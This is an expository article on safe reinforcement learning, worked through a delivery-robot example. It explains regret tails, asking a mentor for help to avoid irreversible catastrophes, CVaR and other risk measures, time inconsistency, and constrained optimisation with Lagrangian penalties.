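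This robot's prolonged mistake is taking the long route, which lowers its return by 8 per trip and hurts nobody. In other tasks, the same mechanism can harm people. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of clinical trials, where large regret can mean that many patients receive the inferior treatment. This could happen if a few patients on the better drug die early in the trial.

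The 1/*x* rule does not hold for every kind of reward. Fan and Glynn found that the tail is generally lighter for discrete rewards, such as success or failure, though the probability still falls only as a power of *x*. Panda and Agrawal showed that two broad classes of reward distribution, including the class of all distributions within fixed bounds, lack the property that produces the exact 1/*x* tail. They also proved that when rewards can take only finitely many values, a version of KL-UCB has exactly the tail that Fan and Glynn's general formula gives. For the robot's two routes, that tail is about 1/*x*<sup>1.09</sup>, which is only slightly lighter than 1/*x*.

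Very large regret is more likely when an algorithm's assumptions about rewards are wrong. When Fan and Glynn simulated an algorithm designed for a reward variance of 1 on rewards with a variance of 2, the probability of very large regret fell only as 1/√*T*. Expected regret then grows at least about as fast as √*T* instead of log *T*. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, even if the algorithm assumes the right variance. With a correlation of 0.5, expected regret grows at least about as fast as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and log *T* is about 14. Real tasks often have such correlations, since bad weather or a worn part can affect many trips in a row.

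### Paying for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to modify KL-UCB so that it explores 1 + *b* times as much, where the designer chooses *b*. Expected regret rises by the same factor, and the probability of a regret above *x* falls at least as fast as 1/*x*<sup>1+*b*</sup>. With *b* = 1, average regret doubles, but in the rough illustration above, the chance of a regret over 1,000 falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The extra exploration also protects against some errors in the assumed variance or correlation. This looks worthwhile if each exploratory action does little harm. In a critical task, however, the exploration may be the dangerous part, and the formula includes that danger only to the extent that the rewards reflect it.

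Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, showed that if an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than every power of *T* on every fixed problem, its probability of very large regret cannot fall exponentially. They therefore gave up logarithmic regret and accepted expected regret of about √*T* on the hardest problems, which is the best possible order there. Their algorithm explores more than standard ones at the beginning and less towards the end. The probability that its regret is proportional to *T* falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*c*√*T*</sup>, where *c* is a positive constant, and they proved that no algorithm with the same worst-case expected regret can do better.

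A designer can protect better against large regret when the number of rounds, *T*, is known in advance. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), the designer lets expected regret on a fixed problem grow as *T*<sup>β</sup>. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above *x* is *e*<sup>−*T*<sup>β</sup></sup> if *T* is known in advance and *e*<sup>−*x*<sup>β</sup></sup> if it is not. With β = ½, 10,000 rounds and a regret of 400, the exponents are −100 and −20. A hospital that fixes the number of patients before a trial could therefore get much stronger protection than one that leaves the end date open.

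### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All of these results assume that the agent can carry on after a mistake. In a bandit, a choice has no effect on later options. Regret guarantees for longer tasks usually assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh in each episode. Foglino and colleagues also maximise a sum over episodes that each restart the task.

A typical guarantee is *sublinear* regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round approaches zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that an agent can meet this standard while making any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average shrinks toward zero. For example, if each destroyed vehicle counts as one unit of regret, an operator who loses 1,000 vehicles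 over a million rounds has an average regret of only 0.001.

They propose a different objective. Let μ<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability that the agent gets through round *t* without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened so far. The agent should maximise the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t = \mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T$$

which is the probability of getting through all *T* rounds. If any crash counts as a catastrophe, the robot's short route has μ = 0.98 and the long route has μ = 1. Over 100 trips, the *sum* of these probabilities is 98 for the short route and 100 for the long one, so the two look nearly alike. The product is 13% for the short route and 100% for the long one. However, the product gives no credit for making deliveries, so a robot that never left the depot would score perfectly.

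An agent that learns purely by trial and error cannot maximise this product, because an untried action might be excellent or disastrous, and the agent can find out only by trying it. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent call a *mentor*, such as a human driver who can take over. The mentor shows what they would do in the current situation, and the agent does that. Regret is now the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent calls the mentor to approach zero as *T* grows.

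### When asking for help is enough

Their first result is that, without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, any algorithm that calls the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has regret approaching 1, the worst possible value, on some problems. In these problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses many tiny risks. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk that averages 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. If the agent calls the mentor far fewer than 10,000 times, it has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Over a million rounds, it takes about 500,000 risky actions, and the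 probability of surviving all of them is about four in a million.

The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region. The second, *local generalisation*, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The agent never has to observe the risks, which is realistic, since people see only whether an accident happened, not how likely it was.

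The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks the mentor to choose and lowers the weights of policies that disagree. In the other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has taken that policy's recommended action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it too. Otherwise it asks for help. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The algorithm requires closer similarity for longer runs, so the *total* risk can fall even though there are more rounds.

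If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup> log *T*, and calls to the mentor grow at most about as fast as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on calls is 100,000 for *n* = 1 and about 720,000 for *n* = 10. With ten numbers, the regret bound is also still above 1 after a million rounds, so it guarantees nothing about safety. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives little practical assurance for a robot on a street, because a camera image contains far more than ten numbers.

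Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions permanently change its situation and it gets only one attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem they describe, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Some earlier guarantees compared an agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state, so an agent in Hell counted as successful because no action there was better than any other. The 2025 paper instead compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, which is nearly the maximum.

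The proof builds on the earlier safety result. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an irreversible mistake can reduce reward by at most one unit per round for the rest of the run. Plaut and colleagues show that total reward regret is at most *T* + 1 times a bound on the irreversible damage. Because that bound shrinks as *T* grows, reward regret grows more slowly than *T*. The number of calls for help also grows more slowly than *T*. For *n* = 10 and a million rounds, the limit on calls falls to about 530,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

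The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, although detecting unfamiliar situations reliably remains an open problem. One of its steps also takes a lot of computation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect the agent would need far fewer calls to the mentor if it began with a set of recorded examples. They would also like future agents to learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after serious food poisoning.

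## How can an agent optimise its worst outcomes instead of its average?

When an agent optimises expected return or expected cumulative return, enough good runs can outweigh a disastrous one. A *risk-sensitive* objective gives the bad runs extra weight. There are several such objectives, but not all of them keep the delivery robot off the short route, and most are harder to optimise than an average.

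### How the objectives score the two routes

Let *G* be the return of one trip, with a crash on the short route again scoring −1,000.

| Objective | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 78 | 70 | short |
| Mean minus 0.001 × variance | 54 | 70 | long |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | 61 | 70 | long |
| Worst case | −1,000 | 70 | long |
| Value at risk, 5% | 100 | 70 | short |
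| Value at risk, 1% | −1,000 | 70 | long |
| CVaR, 5% | −340 | 70 | long |

Investors have used the *mean-variance* objective since the 1950s. It subtracts a penalty for spread:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The short route has a variance of 0.98 × 22² + 0.02 × 1,078² = 23,716, and the long route has none, so the long route scores higher once λ exceeds 8/23,716, or about 0.00034. However, variance penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. A third route that gives 70 on most trips and 1,000 on 2% of them never does worse than the long route, but with λ = 0.002 it scores only about 55. A given λ is also hard to interpret in practice. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) suggests setting a limit on the spread instead, because an operator can more easily say how much variation in delay is acceptable.

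*Exponential utility* passes every return through a curve that becomes very steep for large losses, then converts the average back into units of return:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

For β close to zero, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. At β = −0.001, that approximation values the short route at 66, while the exact value is 61, because the exact formula also depends on how lopsided the returns are. The robot switches to the long route at a β of about −0.00055. β is awkward to choose because it depends on the units of reward (doubling every reward means halving β) and its effect grows quickly. At β = −0.01, the short route is worth about −609.

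The *worst-case* objective scores a policy by its lowest possible return and has no parameters. Kushwaha and colleagues trace it to work by Matthias Heger in 1994. The objective ignores probability, so the short route scores −1,000 whether the robot crashes on one trip in fifty or one in a billion. If the long route also carried a tiny risk of a crash, both routes would score −1,000, and staying in the depot would score highest.

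*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the highest return that a policy falls short of with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup\{z : P(G < z) \le \alpha\}$$

Only 2% of short trips return less than 100, so the 5% VaR of the short route is 100. It would still be 100 if a crash returned minus a million, since VaR doesn't depend on how bad the returns in the tail are. Optimising VaR therefore gives no protection from crashes if the designer sets α even slightly above the crash probability.

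*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) instead fixes a return ρ and maximises the probability of reaching it. Farhi applies this to arriving at a destination within a time budget. For the robot, ρ = 70 favours the long route, which always succeeds, while ρ = 80 favours the short one, because the long route can never reach 80. This objective suits a task with a real deadline, but it doesn't distinguish between missing the target by a little and by a lot.

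*CVaR* averages over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

The worst 5% of short trips consists of the 2% that crash and another 3% that go normally. The CVaR is therefore (0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.03 × 100)/0.05 = −340. Papers often define CVaR more simply as the average of all returns at or below the VaR, but that definition works only for continuous returns. Here it would include every trip and give 78.

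CVaR is a *coherent* measure, meaning it satisfies a standard set of axioms for measuring risk. One axiom is that a policy that never does worse than another must not score worse, which rules out the error that variance causes with the third route. Banking regulations have adopted coherent measures as a gold standard, according to *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023). In reinforcement learning, α is usually between 1% and 10%.

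CVaR gives limited protection against very rare disasters because it multiplies the weight of a bad run by at most 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. If the short route's crash probability is *p*, and *p* is below α, its CVaR is 100 − 1,100*p*/α. With α at 5%, the robot takes the short route when the crash probability is below about one in 733, compared with one in 37 under expected return. A crash risk of one in a million barely lowers the short route's CVaR, which is then 99.98. For harm much rarer than α, CVaR behaves like expected return with a larger penalty, which the designer sets indirectly by choosing α.

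### Why the best plan can look wrong midway

Suppose a flood hits the depot before the day's only trip with probability 5% and reduces the day's return by 2,000. The operator maximises the 5% CVaR of the day's total return. Every flooded day is worse than every dry day, so the worst 5% of days are the flooded ones. If the robot takes the short route after a flood, those days average −2,000 + 78 = −1,922. If it takes the long route, they average −1,930. The best plan at the start of the day is therefore to take the short route after a flood. On dry days, the choice of route doesn't affect the CVaR.

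Once the flood has happened, a robot that computes the 5% CVaR of the remaining trip compares −340 with 70 and chooses the long route. The plan that was best at the start no longer looks best, which is called *time inconsistency*. Expected return avoids this problem because it satisfies Bellman's equation. The robot's change of plan also violates the independence axiom, because mixing each route with the same 95% chance of a dry day reverses the preference between them. The original plan is hard to defend on safety grounds too, since the robot would take its biggest risks on days that had already gone badly.

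The usual way to optimise CVaR starts from a formula by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{y}\left(y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y-G)^+\right]\right)$$

Here *y* is a target return, and (*y* − *G*)<sup>+</sup> is the shortfall below it, or zero if the run reaches it. The best target is the VaR. For the short route without a flood, *y* = 100 gives 100 − 20 × 0.02 × 1,100 = −340, as before.

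With *y* fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average shortfall. Bellman's equation then works again, provided the state includes the return so far. In the flood example, *y* = −1,900 attains the maximum. After a flood, the robot's return is −2,000, so it needs another 100 to reach *y*. The short route falls short by 1,100 with probability 2%, or 22 on average, while the long route always falls short by 30. The robot therefore takes the short route. On a dry day, neither route falls short, because even a crash leaves the total above −1,900. A program can solve this problem for many values of *y* and keep the best result.

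Bastani and colleagues proved that an agent can optimise any weighted average of the quantiles of its return, such as the mean, VaR or CVaR, by choosing actions based only on the current state and the return so far. The return so far can take a continuous range of values, but a program can round each reward up to a multiple of a small number η and lose at most η times the number of steps in an episode.

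Some objectives avoid the problem. With exponential utility, the return so far multiplies the score of every option by the same factor, so a flood would not change the robot's choice of route. The worst case also has a simple recursion, in which the agent assumes the worst next state at each step. Finding the best mean-variance policy is much harder. It is NP-hard even when the agent knows exactly how the environment works, according to Prashanth and Fu, so no efficient general method is known.

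Another option is *dynamic* CVaR, which applies the tail average again at every step. It can be computed recursively, but *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) warns that it is hard to interpret and can make an agent either too cautious or too optimistic. Part of the difficulty is that taking the worst 5% of outcomes at one step, then the worst 5% at the next, covers only 0.25% of two-step runs.

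### A popular shortcut that gives wrong answers

Tracking the return so far greatly enlarges the table of states, so many researchers tracked a *risk level* instead. In the flood example, the risk level is 100% after a flood, meaning that the robot's remaining trip should be judged on all of its outcomes, and 0% after a dry morning. Risk levels are easier to store than returns because they lie between 0% and 100%. A 2015 paper used them to plan for CVaR, and many later papers adopted the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles.

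Hau and colleagues proved that this method can give the wrong answer however finely a program divides up the risk levels. In their counterexample, α is 50% and the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. In the second state it always receives 10. In the first, it can choose a certain 0 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With the certain 0, the worst half of runs averages 0. With the gamble, the worst half averages −14, because it consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4. At the risk level it assigns to the first state, the two actions tie, so a program could pick the gamble and end up with a CVaR of −14.

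The error comes from the order of two choices. CVaR equals the lowest average that an imaginary opponent could produce by making bad outcomes more likely, up to 1/α times their real probability. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent chooses. The decomposition lets the agent respond to the opponent's choice, an advantage it won't have in reality. The method therefore tends to overstate how safe the best policy is, which is more dangerous than understating it.

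The same decomposition correctly measures the CVaR of a *fixed* policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for years. Hau and colleagues also showed that a similar method for a related measure, entropic value at risk, is wrong even for a fixed policy, and proved that a version for VaR is correct. The mistake does not affect methods that track the return accumulated so far.

### Learning from the worst episodes

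The most common training method for CVaR doesn't use a recursion at all. The agent runs a batch of *N* episodes, keeps the worst αN, and adjusts its policy using only those. If *q* is the estimated VaR of the batch and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\,:\,G_i \le q} (G_i - q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

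The last term is the change in θ that would make the actions in episode *i* more likely. Its multiplier, *G<sub>i</sub>* − *q*, is never positive, so the update makes those actions less likely, especially if the episode was among the very worst.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identifies two problems with this method. The method wastes data, since with α = 5% it throws away 19 out of 20 episodes. The second problem, which the paper calls *blindness to success*, is that the method ignores the best episodes, which may contain the strategy the agent needs.

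Their main example is a maze with a short path past a guard post and a long path around it. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. A guard is present in 20% of episodes, and an agent that reaches it loses an average of 32 points. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better 5% CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues trained a standard CVaR agent on batches of 400 episodes. At times it took the long path in up to half of a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 20, so it never learned from them. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst episodes and scored exactly −32 in each. Because *G<sub>i</sub>* equalled *q* in all of them, the adjustment was zero.

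More training doesn't help much. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if 25% of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, an agent that learns from the worst 5% of 400 episodes has less than a one in ten million chance of moving away from that policy within a million updates.

The remedy has two parts. The agent starts by learning from all its episodes and gradually narrows to the worst α over the first 80% of training. A sampling method also gives it more episodes with difficult conditions, such as expensive guards, and corrects the updates for this oversampling. The agent learned the long path only with both parts. Without the gradual narrowing, it still failed to learn from its successful episodes, and without the extra difficult episodes, it learned the short path.

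They also tested the method on a driving task in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader has a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. The target was the worst 1% of episodes. The new method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that the expected-return agent had. The standard CVaR agent did worse than the expected-return agent even on CVaR. A designer who switches to a tail objective without checking the training may therefore get a less safe agent.

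The sampling method needs some control over the conditions in each episode. That is easy in a simulator, but deliberately seeking out dangerous conditions on real streets would create the kind of risk the method is meant to reduce.

### Getting more from the good episodes

More recent methods try to learn from every episode without requiring control of the environment. Mead and colleagues keep all the episodes but cap their returns, so that the agent maximises

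$$\mathbb{E}[\min(G, C)]$$

This provably gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if the cap *C* equals that policy's VaR. For the robot with α = 5%, the right cap is 70. The short route then scores 0.98 × 70 − 20 = 48.6 and the long route 70. If the cap were above about 92, the short route would score higher. The designer doesn't know the right cap in advance, so the method estimates it from recent episodes and keeps it above a chosen minimum.

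Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the guarded maze, with no limit on the total penalty for steps. With capping, the agent learned the long path in all six training runs. A stronger CVaR baseline they built from the widely used algorithm PPO learned it in two of six runs, and the standard method in none. In a simpler maze, capping and the PPO baseline both succeeded in every run, but capping needed only about half as many steps.

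The theorem identifies the right policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and success depended heavily on the minimum cap. In both mazes, agents given the theoretically correct minimum settled on the short path, which is easier to discover, while a lower minimum worked. In a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, capping worked reliably only when the designers first trained an expected-return agent to find a suitable minimum, which took an extra 400,000 steps.

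CVaR is an average of VaRs, and VaR has its own recursion, which lets the agent learn from every episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) therefore adds updates for randomly chosen VaRs in the tail to the usual CVaR updates. It does not optimise a single VaR because the agent would then ignore outcomes worse than that level.

They compared methods in a maze, the spacecraft task and a pole-balancing task, with 10 training runs in each. In the maze, their agents quickly learned the safe path. The standard method learned nothing useful there, and return capping found the safe path in only some runs. In the spacecraft task, only their method came close to landing on the safe side every time.

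Some features of the experiments make these results less general. Every method received only 20 episodes per update, so in the maze, where α was 10%, the standard method learned from only two. Return capping also ran with a simpler update rule than Mead and colleagues had used. In the spacecraft and pole tasks, the danger was random noise added to the reward, with an average of zero. An agent could avoid it without lowering its average return, so these tasks did not test whether an agent would give up return for safety. Mead and colleagues had noticed this weakness in the spacecraft task and added 70 points for landing on the risky side. Luo and Delage left out some standard robot tasks because agents could score well while wandering near the starting point, and they describe designing good risk-averse tasks as a research problem in itself. They have also not proved that the new updates always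 converge on the best policy, although gradually phasing out those updates restores the standard method's guarantees.

Theory also suggests that an agent needs more experience to optimise a tail objective. Bastani and colleagues proved a regret bound for CVaR that is proportional to 1/α, so at α = 5% it is 20 times the corresponding bound for expected return. Actual regret may be lower, but the bound is consistent with the agent seeing few examples of rare events.

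### Learning the whole spread of returns

*Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the full range of returns that could follow each action, rather than only their average. If *Z*(*s*, *a*) is the random return after action *a* in state *s*, then

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

where the sign *D* means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. A program can represent this distribution by a list of quantiles. To learn the 5% quantile, it raises its estimate by 0.05 of a small step whenever a sampled return is above it and lowers it by 0.95 of a step whenever one is below. The movements balance when 5% of the samples fall below the estimate.

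Once the agent has the distribution of returns for each action, it can calculate the action's VaR or CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) proposes that the agent choose the action with the highest weighted average of expected return and a tail measure, both while learning and afterwards. For the robot, the short route has a mean of 78 and a 5% CVaR of −340, so the agent chooses it only if the mean receives more than about 98% of the weight. The method requires only a small change to existing algorithms, and an operator can inspect the predicted returns behind each decision.

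However, it does not solve time inconsistency. The agent judges each action by the tail of the *remaining* return, so after a flood it would choose the long route, whatever the original plan. Théate and Ernst acknowledge that their rule does not exactly optimise their original objective of maximising expected return while limiting the probability of a very low return. Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional methods can also suffer from blindness to success.

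Other work extends these methods to *spectral* risk measures, which replace CVaR's sharp cut-off with a weight for every part of the distribution:

$$\int_0^1 \varphi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du$$

The weight φ averages 1 and never increases as *u* rises, so worse returns count at least as much as better ones. Expected return gives every return a weight of 1. CVaR gives the worst fraction α of returns a weight of 1/α and the rest a weight of zero. An equal mixture of the mean and the 5% CVaR is also spectral, and gives the short route a score of 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × (−340) = −131. The mixture still rewards improvements on ordinary days, which don't affect pure CVaR.

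*Beyond CVaR* (2025) optimises these measures with a distributional method. For a fixed function *h*, its inner step maximises the average of *h*(*G*), with the return so far included in the state. The paper proves that this step converges to the best policy for *h*. This handles time inconsistency as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula does. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) covers learning from both live interaction and recorded data, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies spectral measures to training on human feedback.

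### Does attention to the worst case make agents too cautious?

Critics of risk-sensitive objectives worry that an agent will avoid risk by doing nothing useful. This can happen with the worst-case objective, because any possibility of a crash can keep the robot in the depot. It is less likely with CVaR. If the long route carried a one-in-a-million crash risk, its 5% CVaR would fall only from 70 to about 69.98, so the robot would still make deliveries.

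Much of the excessive caution in experiments comes from poor training. Mead and colleagues tested agents on a game with 16 tokens and six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The standard method, aiming at the worst 20% of games, learned to bet almost nothing and had a CVaR of about zero. Staking an eighth of the tokens each time gives a CVaR of about +1.2 tokens, so the agent was too cautious even by the standard of its own objective. Greenberg and colleagues found similar overcaution in agents that assigned servers to incoming requests. The standard CVaR agent always kept eight servers running, while the improved one kept five and added more when demand rose, and it scored better on both CVaR and average return.

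In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) avoid the sharp cut-off during training by ranking the episodes in each batch and giving the worse ones more weight without discarding the better ones. In six simulated robot-navigation tasks, moderately pessimistic weights reduced accident penalties and also raised total reward. Perfect training on expected return would have produced the highest possible average reward, so the ordinary agents cannot have been fully optimised. Markowitz and colleagues think the pessimistic weights encouraged exploration and kept training focused on what the agents did badly.

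Even with perfect training, the robot would still be somewhat cautious. It gives up an average of 8 points per trip by taking the long route. An operator who chooses CVaR accepts this loss to improve the worst outcomes.

### Would a curved reward scale do the same job?

A defender of expected return can object that none of this is necessary. The designer could put the episode return through a *concave* scale, such as exponential utility, which flattens out as returns rise, so that losses matter more than equal gains. The agent would then maximise an ordinary average of the rescaled returns.

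For CVaR, the objection is partly right. Mead and colleagues' capped return, min(*G*, *C*), is a concave scale, and with the right cap it leads to a policy with the best CVaR. But the right cap depends on the environment. For the robot it is 70, because the long route is best. If engineers made the short route so safe that the robot crashed only once in a million trips, the short route would have the better 5% CVaR and the right cap would become 100. With the cap still at 70, the robot would stay on the long route as long as the short one carried any risk of a crash, because a return above 70 would count only as 70. A fixed scale can match CVaR in one environment and not in another because CVaR is defined by a share of runs, while the scale is defined by amounts of return.

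The designer must also apply the curve to the return of the whole episode. Capping each reward at 70 would score a run with ten rewards of 10 at 100 and a run with a single reward of 100 at 70, although their returns are equal. An agent with a curved scale therefore usually has to track its return so far, as a CVaR agent does. The main exception is an agent with exponential utility.

The fixed scale has the advantage of satisfying the independence axiom. A designer who can say how bad each total return is has good reason to use it, and avoids the odd choices that CVaR leads to after a flood. CVaR is more useful to a designer who can name the share of runs that worries them but cannot put a value on every outcome. Both combine deliveries and damage in one number, so a run can fall in the bad tail because of slow deliveries rather than a crash. A designer who cares specifically about crashes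 can count them in a separate cost signal and limit the CVaR of that cost instead.

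## Should safety be a limit instead of part of the score?

The objectives so far combine deliveries and damage in a single number. A *constrained* objective instead maximises expected return while keeping a separate cost signal below a limit. Kushwaha and colleagues call this the prevalent approach to safe reinforcement learning in recent years. This approach suits operators who can name a tolerable crash rate but cannot say how many deliveries a crash is worth.

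### Keeping harm out of the score

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a task. It lists the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* adds one or more cost signals, each with its own limit. With a single cost signal, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le d$$

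where *C* is the total cost of an episode and *d* is the limit. If the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 when it crashes and 0 otherwise, its expected cost is its crash probability, and a limit of 1% means *d* = 0.01.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the example of a chemical plant to argue for keeping safety separate from the return. The return is the plant's yield, but too much heat or pressure can make the plant explode. They consider it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the return, especially when lives are at stake. They add that a large negative reward for explosions generally makes the agent avoid them, but doesn't tell the designer how probable an explosion is. They prefer to state the highest acceptable probability directly.

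They count a run as 1 if it enters an *error state*, such as an explosion, which ends the run, and as 0 otherwise. They do not discount this number, so its expected value is exactly the probability of an error. With a discount factor of 0.99, an explosion after 500 steps would count for less than a hundredth of an explosion at the start.

Measures of spread in the return can miss this kind of danger. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid-world task, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no more variance in its return than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

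Suppose again that a crash scores −1,000 for the delivery robot, so that the short route returns 78 on average and the long route 70. If the robot takes the short route on a share *p* of its trips, its expected return is 70 + 8*p* and its crash probability is 0.02*p*. If the crash probability is limited to 1%, *p* can be at most one half. The best policy is then to choose the route by coin toss, as in the earlier example, for an expected return of 74. If no crashes are allowed, the robot must always take the long route, which returns 70 on average.

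The limit also makes the best policy less sensitive to the score for a crash. If the operator leaves crashes out of the reward, so that a crashed trip earns 0, the short route returns 98. The robot would always take that route without a limit, but under the 1% limit the best policy is still the even split, which now returns 84.

Unlike a penalty, a limit gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. Suppose a third route returns 77.9 and never leads to a crash. The robot would still take the short route, which returns 78, on half its trips. Over 1,000 trips, it would accept about 10 crashes to gain 50 extra points. Keeping the limit but raising the crash penalty in the reward can prevent this. If a crash scored −1,100, the short route would return 76 and the robot would always choose the third route.

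### Finding the right price for a crash

For a small task with known probabilities, a program can find the best policy by *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear limits. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For the robot, the program maximises 78*x* + 70*y* subject to *x* + *y* = 1 and 0.02*x* ≤ 0.01, where *x* and *y* are the frequencies of its two actions. The solution is *x* = *y* = ½.

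Larger tasks usually call for the *Lagrangian* method, which charges the agent a price λ for each unit of cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - d\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

With λ fixed, this is an ordinary reward problem in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost. Training then goes as follows:

1. Set λ to a starting value, such as zero.
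2. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Run the policy and estimate its average cost.
4. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + α(cost − *d*)), where α is a step size.
5. Return to step 2.

No fixed charge per crash makes the robot prefer the best policy, an even split between the two routes, to every other policy. With a charge of λ per crash, the short route is worth 78 − 0.02λ and the long route 70, so they tie at λ = 400. This charge comes on top of the original −1,000, so a crash scores −1,400 in total, the same threshold as under expected return. If λ is below 400, the robot always takes the short route and breaks the limit, and if λ is above 400, it always takes the long route and gives up return that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 400, every mixture of the two routes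 scores 70, so the robot has no reason to choose the even split.

Suppose α is 15,000 and the robot learns the best route each time the crash penalty changes. The penalty rises from 0 to 150, 300 and then 450, when the robot switches to the long route. The crashes stop, so the penalty falls back to 300 and the robot returns to the short route. From then on it alternates between the two routes. Its average crash rate is 1% and its average return is 74, the same as the best constrained policy, but no single policy it follows has those figures.

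The average is correct because of a property called *strong duality*. For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least the best return within the limit, and at the right λ the two are equal. For the robot, that highest value is 78 − 0.01λ when λ is below 400 and 70 + 0.01λ when it is above, so the minimum is 74. A designer can get a suitable policy by drawing one at random from those produced during training, but the last policy alone may be unsafe.

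A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to crashes above the permitted rate. If the penalty is 500 per crash, always taking the short route scores 78 − 500 × 0.01 = 73, always taking the long route scores 70, and splitting evenly between them scores 74. But the penalty now depends on the policy's overall crash rate, so the agent can no longer treat it as part of each step's reward.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts with most of the weight on risk and increases the weight on return until the risk exceeds the limit. It looks for policies that make no random choices, so for the robot it would choose the long route. An operator who dislikes deciding people's exposure to risk at random might accept this, even though it loses 4 points per trip.

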